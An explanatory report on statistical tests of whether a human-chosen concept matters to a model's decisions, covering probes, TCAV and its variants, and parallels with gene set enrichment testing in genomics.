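# Statistical tests of whether a human-defined concept matters to a model's decisions

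## What it means to test whether a concept matters

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photo and returns a label. Suppose one labels a photo "zebra", and someone asks whether the stripes mattered. Nobody programmed a variable for stripes into the network, so there is no number to look up. Researchers instead choose the concept, gather examples of it, and use a statistical test to decide whether it matters to the network's decisions. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates such a test with zebras and stripes. Other researchers ask similar questions about language models, using concepts such as truthfulness or grammatical tense.

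In a finding such as "stripes matter to the zebra label, p < 0.05", the word "matter" can mean at least three different things. The p-value comes from testing a precise hypothesis, which may not match any of them.

### Layers, activations and gradients

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit takes a numerical value, its activation, for each input. A layer of 1,000 units therefore turns a photo into a list of 1,000 numbers, which is also a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. Later layers compute from that list, and the last one produces a score for each class, such as "zebra" or "horse".

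A gradient describes how a score responds to very small changes in the activations. Suppose a toy layer has two units, and the zebra score rises at a rate of 2 as the first unit increases and falls at a rate of 1 as the second increases. The gradient is then (2, −1). When both units change together, the score's rate of change is found by multiplying the gradient by the direction of movement, entry by entry, and adding the results. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the score rises at a rate of 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. A different photo will usually have a different gradient.

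Directions are useful because a model may represent stripes across hundreds of units, with no single unit devoted to them. Kim and colleagues look for a direction that separates the model's activations for photos of stripes from its activations for random photos, and call it a concept activation vector (CAV).

The striped photos are a concept set, which is a group of inputs or features that humans picked to stand for a concept. For some of their concepts, Kim and colleagues collected just 30 photos from a search engine, and for others they used an existing dataset with the concept already labelled. A concept set can also consist of parts of the network, such as a group of units. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a set of data points and ask how closely the network's own groupings of data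 match the human one. On this definition, the word "stripes" plays no part in the computation, so if all 30 photos show striped shirts, the test is about striped shirts.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and power

A null hypothesis is the claim that an analyst tries to reject, usually that some effect is zero. For example, it might state that stripes make no difference to the zebra score. Suppose an analyst scores the importance of stripes at 0.8. If stripes truly made no difference, and the score would still reach 0.8 or higher in 3 of every 100 repeats of the study, the p-value is 0.03.

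*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation holds, including the null hypothesis. A small p-value is therefore evidence against the assumptions taken together, and it doesn't show which one is wrong. The null may be false, or the analyst may have treated related measurements as independent, or run six versions of the test and published the best one.

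Analysts normally choose a cut-off in advance, most often 0.05, and reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below it. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive. With a cut-off of 0.05, an analyst who tests many true null hypotheses will reject about 5% of them, if the test's other assumptions hold. A test can also miss a real effect, which is a false negative. The test's power is the probability, before the study begins, that it will reject the null hypothesis when an effect of a stated size exists. A test with 80% power for an effect of that size will miss it one time in five.

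Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found that students, clinicians and even methodology instructors persistently get these definitions wrong. A common error is to take the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Another is to take statistical significance for practical importance. Greenland and colleagues point out that a large enough study can make a very minor effect significant. This calls for special care with neural networks, because running a classifier on another 10,000 photos costs almost nothing, whereas large medical studies are expensive.

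### Three claims behind one word

Someone who finds that stripes "matter" to a model may mean only that the concept is readable, i.e. that an observer can tell from the model's activations whether the input has stripes. The usual tool for checking this is a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from a layer's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found a great deal of information in activations. It adds that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information.

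A probe can detect a concept in a model's activations even when the concept is no use for the model's task, so the probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the concept affects the model's decisions. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some networks, they kept only training pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They then probed the networks' activations for tense. In one design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a matching network trained on the same amount of text in mixed tenses. Guessing would have given 50%. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the researchers started a network of the same design from random vectors instead, the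 probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

A different claim is that the output is sensitive to the concept, meaning that the zebra score changes when the activations move slightly along the stripes direction. This alone shows little, because the score is sensitive to almost every direction. In the toy layer above, every movement changes the score except movement along the line through (1, 2), whether or not the direction means anything to a human. A set of randomly chosen images also yields a CAV, so Kim and colleagues require scores that stay consistent over many training runs with fresh random images. Sensitivity is also local, since a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and removing stripes altogether could have a much larger or smaller effect than the gradient suggests.

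Most people who ask about the zebra probably have a third claim in mind, that the output depends on stripes more than on other concepts. "Depends" means that the output would change if the concept were removed, and "more than" requires a comparison with other concepts, such as dots or mesh patterns. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested dependence by erasing properties such as part of speech from the internal representations of the language model BERT and measuring how its word predictions changed. They found that how well a probe could recover a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task.

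Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, brought all three claims into a single experiment. They instructed a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and took a probe that reads truth from its activations. They broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Then they ranked the features twice, by alignment with the probe and by the gradient of the model's answer. The two top-16 lists had two features in common. The test was to delete features and count how many answers flipped:

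- Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists (drawn from longer versions of them) flipped 13% of answers. With 54 such features the figure was 27%.
- Deleting 16 features that ranked high for the probe alone flipped 6%.
- Deleting 16 random features flipped 1%.

The ordering looks reliable, since it held over five repeats and on data not used for the ranking. The size of the gap is less certain, because it narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% on the held-out data. Gradients also helped to pick the winning group, so part of the result only confirms that gradients predict the effect of deletion. On 800 statements, deleting the shared features turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", with no gain in accuracy. The model's answers therefore depend on those features, but this is not enough to say that the features are truth in the sense a human means.

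A concept can also be readable at layers where the model's behaviour does not depend on it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on the model Chameleon-7B distinguished spatial problems from logical ones with perfect accuracy at all 32 layers, but that interventions affected the model's behaviour at only some of them.

Each claim has its own null hypothesis. The null for readability is that the probe does no better than guessing. The null for sensitivity is that moving along the direction has no effect, or no consistent one. The null for comparative dependence is that the concept matters no more than other concepts do. Rejecting one of these nulls does not reject the other two.

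### Sets of genes

Genomics researchers ran into a similar problem in the early 2000s. Cells copy their active genes into RNA, and the amount of RNA from a gene is that gene's expression level. Laboratory instruments can measure the expression levels of thousands of genes at once in a tissue sample. *Gene Set Analysis* (Maleki, Ovens and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting data as a table with a row for each gene and a column for each sample, with some samples from people with a disease and others from people without it.

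Such a table has far more genes than people, which makes single genes hard to judge. Mootha and colleagues (2003), in *PGC-1alpha-responsive genes involved in oxidative phosphorylation are coordinately downregulated in human diabetes*, measured over 22,000 genes in muscle from 43 men, including 18 with type 2 diabetes and 17 with normal glucose tolerance. No single gene differed significantly between these two groups after correction for the number of tests, so the researchers tested gene sets, which are groups of genes that share an annotated function or pathway. They had compiled 149 sets without looking at the results. The top set contained 106 genes involved in oxidative phosphorylation, the process by which cells turn fuel into usable energy. Single genes typically dropped by only about 20%, but 94 of the 106 were lower in the diabetic men.

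To get a p-value, Mootha and colleagues shuffled the diagnoses among the men 1,000 times and rescored all the gene sets each time. In 29 shuffles, the highest score was above the highest score in the real data, so p = 0.029. Maleki and colleagues point out that the null hypothesis was that *no* gene set is associated with the diagnosis, and that rejecting it supports only the conclusion that at least one is. The p-value is therefore not specific to oxidative phosphorylation.

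Researchers today rarely compile their own gene sets. The Molecular Signatures Database (MSigDB, 2026) gathers them from published studies, the pathway database Reactome and the Gene Ontology, a controlled vocabulary for what genes do. The Gene Ontology alone supplied 22,251 human sets in July 2026 (Bader Lab, *Gene Set Statistics for Release July_02_2026*, 2026). Statisticians have argued for two decades about what a test on such a set shows. One distinction from that debate also appeared in the zebra example. *Fifteen Years of Gene Set Analysis for High-Throughput Genomic Data* (Das, McClain and Rai, 2020) separates self-contained null hypotheses, under which the set has no association at all, from competitive ones, under which it has no more association than the genes outside it.

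### How far the comparison goes

The two kinds of study line up as follows.

| Gene expression study | Concept test |
|---|---|
| Gene | Unit, or direction in a layer |
| Person | Input, such as a photo |
| Expression level of a gene in a person | Activation of a unit on an input |
| Disease status | The model's output |
| Gene set | Concept set |
| Annotation database | Probe dataset (the labelled examples that supply concept sets) |

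This comparison is this report's own argument, and no published work seems to make it in full. The closest work may be *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (2024), which uses gene sets as the concepts for labelling features that a sparse autoencoder finds inside a model of gene expression. Whether the statistical disputes over gene sets also apply to concept tests is a separate question.

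One row of the table fits loosely. A gene set is a list of genes, so its proper counterpart is a list of units. Thirty photos of stripes are a list of inputs, which correspond to people. The photos are linked to units only through the CAV, which gives every unit in the layer a weight, whereas a gene set either includes or excludes each gene.

The larger difference between patients and networks is that a researcher can do almost anything to a network. A patient has one diagnosis, and researchers may not switch off a patient's genes to see whether the diabetes goes away. An analyst can query a network a million more times, delete features halfway through a computation, as Tiwari and colleagues did, or retrain it on data where the concept is useless, as Ravichander and colleagues did. Cultured cells are only a partial substitute for patients, because biologists can disable their genes but the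 cells don't have diabetes. The January 2026 release of MSigDB added 62 gene sets based on screens that disabled genes in cells and measured survival, with data from 1,106 cell lines.

The direction of causation is also clearer in a network, because the activations produce the output, never the reverse. In the muscle study, low expression might contribute to diabetes, result from it, or share a cause with it, and shuffling diagnoses cannot show which.

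Network researchers can intervene freely, but they can still learn from researchers who could only observe, because the result of an intervention needs a comparison. The 13% of flipped answers in the Gemma experiment would be hard to interpret without the 6% and the 1% beside it. Making those comparisons required decisions about which other features to delete, how many, and how to sample them. Gene set researchers have argued over these kinds of decisions for two decades.

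## How concept activation vectors are tested against random images

Kim and colleagues' method for image classifiers, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), uses random images as a comparison. It first produces a score between 0 and 1 for whether a concept, such as stripes, matters to the model's decisions. A significance test then checks whether that score remains consistent when the random images change.

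### From photos to a score

The analyst needs a trained network, which stays unchanged throughout, and three collections of photos: striped things, random things and zebras. The analyst does not use the zebra photos to find the stripes direction.

The analyst picks one layer, runs the striped and random photos through the network, and records the layer's activations for each photo. In many image networks, these activations form a grid with a width, a height and several channels, which Kim and colleagues flatten into one list of numbers. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports that this list has 100,352 numbers after the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and over a million in the last layer of a more recent model.

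A linear classifier then learns to separate the striped activations from the random ones. It gives each unit a weight, adds up the weighted activations, and classifies an image as striped when the total passes a threshold. The points where the total equals the threshold form a flat boundary in the activation space. The weights form a vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side. Scaled to length 1, this vector is the CAV.

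A flat boundary can almost always separate 120 points perfectly in a 100,352-dimensional space, however the analyst labels them, so some direction will separate nearly any 60 photos from any other 60. Accuracy on held-out photos is more informative than finding a boundary, and Kim and colleagues measure it. They also check what a CAV represents by using it to sort other pictures. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes.

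The next step is the sensitivity, which says how the zebra score changes when one photo's activations move slightly along the CAV:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the activations of layer $l$ on photo $x$, and $v_C^l$ is the CAV of concept $C$ in that layer. The function $h_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for class $k$. The calculation multiplies the gradient by the CAV, as in the toy layer with two units.

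The TCAV score is the share of the class's photos with a positive sensitivity:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of class-}k\text{ photos with } S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0}{\text{number of class-}k\text{ photos}}$$

Suppose four zebra photos have sensitivities of 0.3, 0.1, −0.05 and 0.2. Three of the four are positive, so the score is 0.75. This means that a small step towards stripes raises the model's zebra score for three of the four photos, not that stripes account for 75% of the zebra label.

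The score would still be 0.75 if the third photo had a sensitivity of −5, because only the signs count. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could take size into account. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) proposes one, partly because a sensitivity near zero can change sign from one batch of random images to the next. It replaces each photo's 0 or 1 with $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is the photo's sensitivity, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how steep the rise is. With $\alpha = 10$, the four zebra photos get values of about 1.00, 0.84, 0.31 and 0.98, which average to a score of 0.78.

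### The test as published

Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times to see whether the score stays consistent. Each time, they train the classifier on the same striped photos and a new batch of random ones.

They then apply a two-sided t-test to the scores. The null hypothesis is that the mean score is 0.5, and the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s / \sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{T}$ is the mean of the scores, $s$ their standard deviation and $n$ the number of runs. "Two-sided" means that very low scores count as well as very high ones. A score near 0 means that a step towards the concept lowers the class score, or leaves it unchanged, for nearly every photo in the class. Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of hypotheses. They set that number at 2, which would turn a cut-off of 0.05 into 0.025, although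 their experiments cover many more combinations of concept, class and layer.

As evidence that the test works, "Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" reports a misleading result that the test filtered out. In the mixed4a layer of the network GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras. The test eliminated the CAVs in that layer, and among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept.

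This is encouraging but puzzling, because a concept with a high *average* score could not have failed the test with 500 runs. Scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation much above 0.5, so the denominator of $t$ is at most about 0.022. At a cut-off of 0.025, any mean score below 0.45 or above 0.55 is therefore significant. Perhaps "dotted" scored high only in some runs, or perhaps the test used far fewer than 500 runs. This is also only one example, and "dotted" looked misleading because we already know that zebras have stripes.

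### Random concepts as the yardstick

In another version of the test, which is now common, the analyst also makes random concepts by treating one set of random images as a concept and training a classifier to separate it from another random set. The analyst then tests whether the scores for stripes differ on average from the scores for these random concepts.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) normally train 30 CAVs per concept, using the same concept photos but a different random set each time. They train the random CAVs on pairs of random sets. They then compare the two groups of scores with Welch's t-test, which does not assume that both groups are equally spread out, and consider the concept meaningful if p is below 0.01. They call the mean random score "the null" and compare every other score with it.

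They find that this mean is often very close to 0.5. This is expected because swapping the roles of two random sets reverses the CAV's direction and changes the sign of every sensitivity, so a score of 0.8 becomes 0.2. The average over both orders is therefore 0.5, as long as no sensitivity is exactly zero. Single random CAVs can still score close to 0 or 1. The published test uses only the expected average of 0.5, whereas the comparison with random concepts also accounts for how widely the random scores vary.

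Nicolson and colleagues attribute the comparison with random CAVs to Kim and colleagues, but the methods section of Kim's paper describes only the comparison with 0.5. The public TCAV code may explain the discrepancy, because its plotting function, `plot_results()`, compares concept scores with random scores. The function uses an ordinary t-test, which assumes that both sets of scores have equal spread, and applies no Bonferroni correction. If a concept fails the test, the plot shows an asterisk instead of its bar.

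| | Compares concept scores with | Test | Cut-off for p | Runs per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, as published | The fixed value 0.5 | One-sample t-test | α/2 | Typically 500 |
| Public TCAV code | Scores of random concepts | Ordinary two-sample t-test | 0.05 by default | The user decides |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Scores of random concepts | Welch's t-test | 0.01 | 30 by default |

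Kim and colleagues' instructions for their code include an example call that sets the number of random experiments to 2. The example is presumably meant to show the syntax, but someone who copies it will run a very different test from the one in the paper.

The code may also differ from the paper in how it calculates sensitivity. A forum post, *Gradient of activation arrays*, quotes a function from one version of the code. According to a comment in the code, the gradient points towards a lower *probability* of the class, so the function counts a negative product of gradient and CAV as a positive sensitivity. The paper's formula instead uses the class's score before the network converts scores into probabilities, and a class's score can rise while its probability falls. For example, if a step towards stripes raises the zebra score by 1 and the horse score by 3, the probability of "zebra" may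 well go down.

Other software leaves the test out. In PyTorch Concepts, the function *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score* returns only the score, and the documentation treats the significance test as part of the user's experimental protocol. It describes that test as a comparison with CAVs fitted to random *labels*, which is another control. So a result reported as "significant according to TCAV" is incomplete without what the scores were compared with, which test was used and how many runs there were.

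### Another concept as the negative set

Random photos are a weak contrast when concepts are closely related. A CAV for brown hair trained against random photos will resemble one for black hair, since both separate hair from everything else. Kim and colleagues therefore also train classifiers to separate one concept from another, and call the result a relative CAV. For stripes, the negative set can combine photos of dots and meshes. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs for many of their best-known results, including the importance of stripes to a model's classification of zebras.

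Sensitivity to a relative CAV can be positive even when the concept lowers the class score. Suppose each CAV is the average activation for one set of images minus the average for another. Before any scaling, a zebra photo has a sensitivity of −0.1 to stripes against random photos and −0.4 to dots against the same photos. Its sensitivity to stripes against dots is then −0.1 − (−0.4) = 0.3. This is positive because, although steps towards either pattern lower the zebra score, dots lower it more. A high relative score therefore supports the claim that stripes count for more than dots, but not the claim that stripes raise the zebra score.

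The published significance test uses different random images in each run, but a relative CAV has no random images, and the paper does not specify what to vary instead. The analyst could, for example, draw a different subset of the dotted and meshed photos for each run. The p-value would then reflect variation among those photos.

### Other ways to find the direction

Kim and colleagues take the CAV from a classifier trained to separate two groups of photos. The direction that best separates the groups can differ from the direction in which activations move when a photo gains stripes.

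Suppose one unit responds to both stripes and brightness, and a second responds only to brightness. Adding stripes raises the first unit's activation by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged, so the stripes direction is (1, 0). But some photos are brighter than others, which makes it harder to distinguish striped photos from random ones using the first unit alone. A good classifier corrects for some of this variation by subtracting part of the second unit's activation. If the activations within each group are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the best boundary has the normal vector (1, −0.8).

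Suppose a zebra photo has a gradient of (0.5, 1). Its sensitivity is 0.5 along (1, 0) and 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 along (1, −0.8). Scaling the vectors to length 1 doesn't change either sign. The photo therefore counts for stripes under one method and against them under the other, even though the classifier performs its own task well.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call signals such as brightness distractors, and propose a "pattern CAV" that does not use them to improve separation. When each photo either has the concept or lacks it, the pattern CAV is the difference between the two groups' average activations:

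$$v_{\text{pattern}} = \bar{a}_{\text{concept}} - \bar{a}_{\text{random}}$$

The pattern CAV was tested on images where the concept could be added or removed, for example by stamping a time on photos of skin lesions. Pairs of images with and without the timestamp provided a true direction for comparison. On three datasets and at all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, the pattern CAV lay closer to the true direction than the classifier's CAV did, even though the classifier's CAV separated the two groups more accurately.

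Classifier CAVs also depend on settings unrelated to the concept. Pahde and colleagues found them sensitive to the scale of the activations, the random seed and the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights), particularly with few examples. *Probing the Probes* (2025) explains that if the two groups are perfectly separable and there is no penalty, the best-fitting weights of a logistic classifier grow without limit, so only their direction is usable. Adding a penalty amounts to making an assumption about how the weights are distributed, and the two standard penalties correspond to different assumptions.

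Averages also have a weakness, because they include every difference between the two groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) agrees that pattern CAVs handle noise better, but warns that they go wrong when the concept's label is correlated with other concepts. If timestamps appear only on photos of melanoma, the difference in averages mixes the timestamp with the melanoma. The paper's remedy is to take all the examples, with and without the concept, from a single class. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) also starts from pattern CAVs, then tries to separate the directions of correlated concepts.

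Another reason to avoid classifiers is that training them 500 times for every concept and layer takes a long time. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose FastCAV, which subtracts the average of *all* the photos from the average of the concept photos. They found it 46.4 times faster on average than training a support vector machine, the usual linear classifier for this purpose, and report that it led to similar conclusions in TCAV.

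FastCAV and the pattern CAV have different formulas, but they always point the same way. With $n_C$ concept photos and $n_R$ random ones,

$$\bar{a}_{\text{concept}} - \bar{a}_{\text{all}} = \frac{n_R}{n_C + n_R}\,(\bar{a}_{\text{concept}} - \bar{a}_{\text{random}})$$

The fraction is positive, so it changes only the vector's length, and the two methods produce the same TCAV score from the same photos. Schmalwasser and colleagues also show that their direction matches a support vector machine's under certain conditions. One condition is that activations within each group vary equally in all directions, with no correlation between units. The brightness example doesn't meet that condition, and real layers probably often don't either.

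All these methods assume that a single direction can represent the concept. Concept activation regions, which Schnoor and colleagues list among the extensions of TCAV, instead represent a concept as a region of the activation space.

### Two medical uses

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 (none) to 4 (the most severe). For grade 4, the signs doctors look for had high scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm had a fairly high score, even though doctors associate it with grade 2. This is consistent with another finding, that the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight at grade 1. These findings do not establish that the aneurysms caused the errors. Testing that would require changing the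 aneurysm signal and seeing whether the grades improve.

In *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023) applied the method to recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They trained one version of a model to detect seizures and another to tell left from right fist movements, whether real or imagined. Some concepts came from events that experts had labelled in recordings, such as particular abnormal discharges. Others combined a frequency band with a region of the cortex, such as alpha waves in an area that controls movement. For random concepts, they used stretches of recording taken mostly from people at rest.

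The seizure study states the null hypothesis as a score of 0.5 but compares the concept's scores with those of 50 random concepts. It also replaces the t-test with the Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the scores, because the scores clearly did not follow a normal distribution. The result describes the model, not the brain. The model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on seizures and on non-seizures) was only 73%, so a concept could matter a great deal to its output and still be a poor sign of a seizure.

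## Two null hypotheses: no effect, or no more effect than other sets

Kim and colleagues compare a concept's TCAV scores with the fixed value 0.5, while Nicolson and colleagues compare them with the scores of random concepts. Researchers who test gene sets face the same choice. They can test whether a set's genes differ at all between sick and healthy people, or whether they differ more than other genes do. These two questions can have opposite answers on the same data, as two common gene set tests help to show.

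### Counting the overlap

The simpler test counts how many changed genes belong to the set. To find the changed genes, the analyst tests each gene separately for a difference in expression between the two groups of people and lists those that pass a cut-off such as p < 0.05. This was the most popular approach when Goeman and Bühlmann (2007) reviewed the field in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*.

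Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 genes are on the list, and a set of 100 genes contains 50 of them.

| | On the list | Not on the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the set | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Outside the set | 2,950 | 6,950 | 9,900 |
| Total | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

If the set had no connection with the list, it would resemble 100 genes drawn at random, and about 30 of them would be on the list. The probability of drawing exactly $k$ listed genes is

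$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{3000}{k}\binom{7000}{100-k}}{\binom{10000}{100}}$$

The numerator counts the ways to pick $k$ listed genes and $100-k$ unlisted ones, and the denominator counts the ways to pick any 100 genes. These probabilities form the hypergeometric distribution. Adding the probabilities from $k = 50$ up gives a p-value of about 0.00002. For a set with 30 listed genes, the p-value would be about 0.54.

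The cut-off discards a lot of information, since a gene with p = 0.051 counts no more than one with p = 0.9. The loss is serious when many genes change slightly, as in the muscle study of diabetic men. *Gene set enrichment analysis* (Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues, 2005) reports that an overlap test on those data gives the oxidative phosphorylation genes a p-value of 0.08, while the paper's own method gives 0.008.

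### Walking down a ranked list

Gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA) uses every gene, without a cut-off. Mootha and colleagues used an early version in the muscle study, and Subramanian and colleagues revised it.

The analyst ranks all the genes by how strongly their expression correlates with the diagnosis, then walks down the list keeping a running sum. The sum rises at each gene in the set and falls at each gene outside it. After $i$ genes, it is

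$$\sum_{\substack{j \le i \\ j \text{ in set}}} \frac{|r_j|}{R} \;-\; \sum_{\substack{j \le i \\ j \text{ outside}}} \frac{1}{N - m}$$

where $r_j$ is the correlation of the $j$-th gene, $R$ is the total of $|r_j|$ over the set, $N$ is the number of genes and $m$ is the size of the set. The enrichment score is the value of the running sum that lies farthest from zero. Here is a toy list of seven genes, three of which belong to the set:

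| Position | Correlation | In the set? | Step | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | Yes | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.5 | No | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.3 | Yes | +0.30 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.2 | No | −0.25 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.1 | Yes | +0.10 | 0.50 |
| 6 | −0.4 | No | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7 | −0.5 | No | −0.25 | 0.00 |

The enrichment score is 0.65. The set's genes up to that point, here those in positions 1 and 3, are its "leading edge". Subramanian and colleagues treat them as the core of the set.

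The early version didn't weight the steps by correlation, so a set whose genes clustered in the middle of the list could score well. In a comparison of male and female cells, a set of immune genes had a p-value of 0.023 under the early version and 0.54 under the revised one. Maleki and colleagues describe another example, constructed by Damian and Gorfine, in which the early version fails. Only the genes in the top 10% of a list have changed, and they form one set. The genes in the next 50% form a second set, which scores higher than the first by 4 to 3 even though none of its genes have changed. The revised formula gives the changed set 1.0 and the unchanged one 0.8.

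As in the muscle study, the analyst then shuffles the diagnoses many times and rescores each set. In the revised version, a set's p-value is the share of its own shuffled scores that are at least as extreme as its real score, counting only shuffled scores with the same sign as the real one.

### What the two nulls state

Goeman and Bühlmann distinguish two null hypotheses about a gene set $G$:

- **Self-contained:** no genes in $G$ have changed.
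- **Competitive:** the genes in $G$ have changed at most as often as the genes outside it.

Both nulls are about the genes that have truly changed, and the analyst's list is only an estimate of which genes those are. Suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 genes have truly changed.

| Changed genes in a set of 100 | Self-contained null | Competitive null |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | True | True |
| 30 | False | True |
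| 50 | False | False |

With 30 changed genes, the set has the same proportion of changed genes as the rest, where 2,970 of 9,900 (30%) have changed. Someone could truthfully report that the set is associated with the disease, even though its association is no stronger than that of the genes outside it.

A set without changed genes can't have more of them than the rest, so whenever the self-contained null is true, the competitive null is true too. A self-contained test therefore almost always has more power. Goeman and Bühlmann build one by counting the genes in the set with p < 0.05. In a set of 100 genes, about 5 would pass by chance if nothing had changed. If the genes were also independent, the probability of 30 or more passing would be less than one in a trillion. The overlap test is not significant for the same 30 genes.

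Power is one reason Goeman and Bühlmann prefer self-contained tests. Another is that when a set contains only one gene, a self-contained test agrees with the ordinary single-gene test, as they think a test for sets should. In the example, the overlap test instead gives any listed gene a p-value of 3,000/10,000 = 0.3, however strong the evidence for that gene. A self-contained test also works on the set of all genes, which is a useful check that the data contain any signal. A competitive test can't do this because there are no other genes to compare with.

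They also object that competitive testing is a "zero-sum game", a phrase they take from Allison and colleagues. If 2,000 more genes change outside the set with 50 changed genes, then 4,950 of the 9,900 outside genes have changed. That is 50%, so the set no longer stands out, even though the set itself is the same as before.

Their last reason is practical. Shuffling the people gives valid p-values for a self-contained null, whereas the usual competitive tests wrongly treat genes as independent draws.

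Goeman and Bühlmann concede that the extra power of self-contained tests has a drawback. When cancer tissue is compared with normal tissue, every gene set may contain a changed gene, and then rejecting the self-contained null reveals little about any of them. *Integrative set enrichment testing for multiple omics platforms* notes the related objection that one changed gene may be enough for a rejection. Reviewers still disagree about which null to prefer. *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis* reports that self-contained methods generally had more power in comparisons. *Genome-Wide Gene-Set Analysis Approaches in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* describes competitive tests as better suited to biologically meaningful conclusions, though vulnerable to confounding. Greater power doesn't settle the dispute, because a self-contained test detects whether a set changed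 at all, not whether it changed more than others.

Efron and Tibshirani (2007), in *On testing the significance of sets of genes*, simulated 50 sets of 20 genes and raised the expression of ten genes in every set by the same amount in the treated group. When they shuffled the treatment labels, all 50 sets looked significant. When they regrouped the genes into random sets, none of the original sets stood out. Both results are correct, because every set had changed but none had changed more than the others.

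They found a similar result in real data from two classes of breast cancer patients. They assembled 129 random sets of 25 genes, and 113 of them were enriched according to a test based on shuffled labels.

### Laughter, social defeat and breast cancer

Cancer researchers often find a group of genes, called a signature, that responds to some process in mice or cultured cells, and then check whether the signature's expression predicts how long patients survive. If it does, they conclude that the process matters in human cancer. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tested this reasoning in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, using signatures that should have nothing to do with cancer.

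One signature came from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, another from the brains of mice that had suffered social defeat, and the third from skin cells at different places on the body. For each signature, Venet and colleagues weighted the genes so that their average varied as much as possible among 295 breast cancer patients. They then split the patients at the median of this average and compared the survival of the two halves. The difference was significant for all three signatures.

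Of 1,890 gene sets from MSigDB, covering all of biomedicine, 67% were associated with survival at p < 0.05. Among random sets of the same sizes, 77% met that threshold and 30% reached p < 0.00001. The self-contained null was evidently false for most sets of genes, so rejecting it was not evidence that a particular process mattered.

Venet and colleagues then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random sets of equal size. They confirmed that 42 of the 47 were associated with survival, but 11 did worse than the median random set, and only 18 did better than 95% of the random sets. The abstract says 28 were not significantly better than random sets, one fewer than these counts imply. Either way, most of the signatures passed a self-contained test but failed a competitive one.

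Larger gene sets were much more likely to be associated with survival. A single gene had a 26% chance of being associated at p < 0.05, while over 90% of random sets of more than 100 genes were. At the sizes of the two largest signatures, 714 and 1,345 genes, all 1,000 random sets were significant. This would be expected if many genes share a weak signal, because averaging over more genes cancels their individual noise and leaves the shared signal.

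The shared part was mostly proliferation, the rate at which cells divide. To measure it, Venet and colleagues picked the 131 genes whose expression most closely followed that of PCNA, a standard marker of dividing cells, across 36 normal tissues. A patient's proliferation index was the median expression of these genes. They then used regression to remove the part of each gene's expression that the index could predict, and tested the signatures again. Most of the association with survival disappeared, although a few signatures stayed strongly associated. As a control, they shuffled the index among patients before adjusting. The associations remained, so the regression step alone did not explain their loss.

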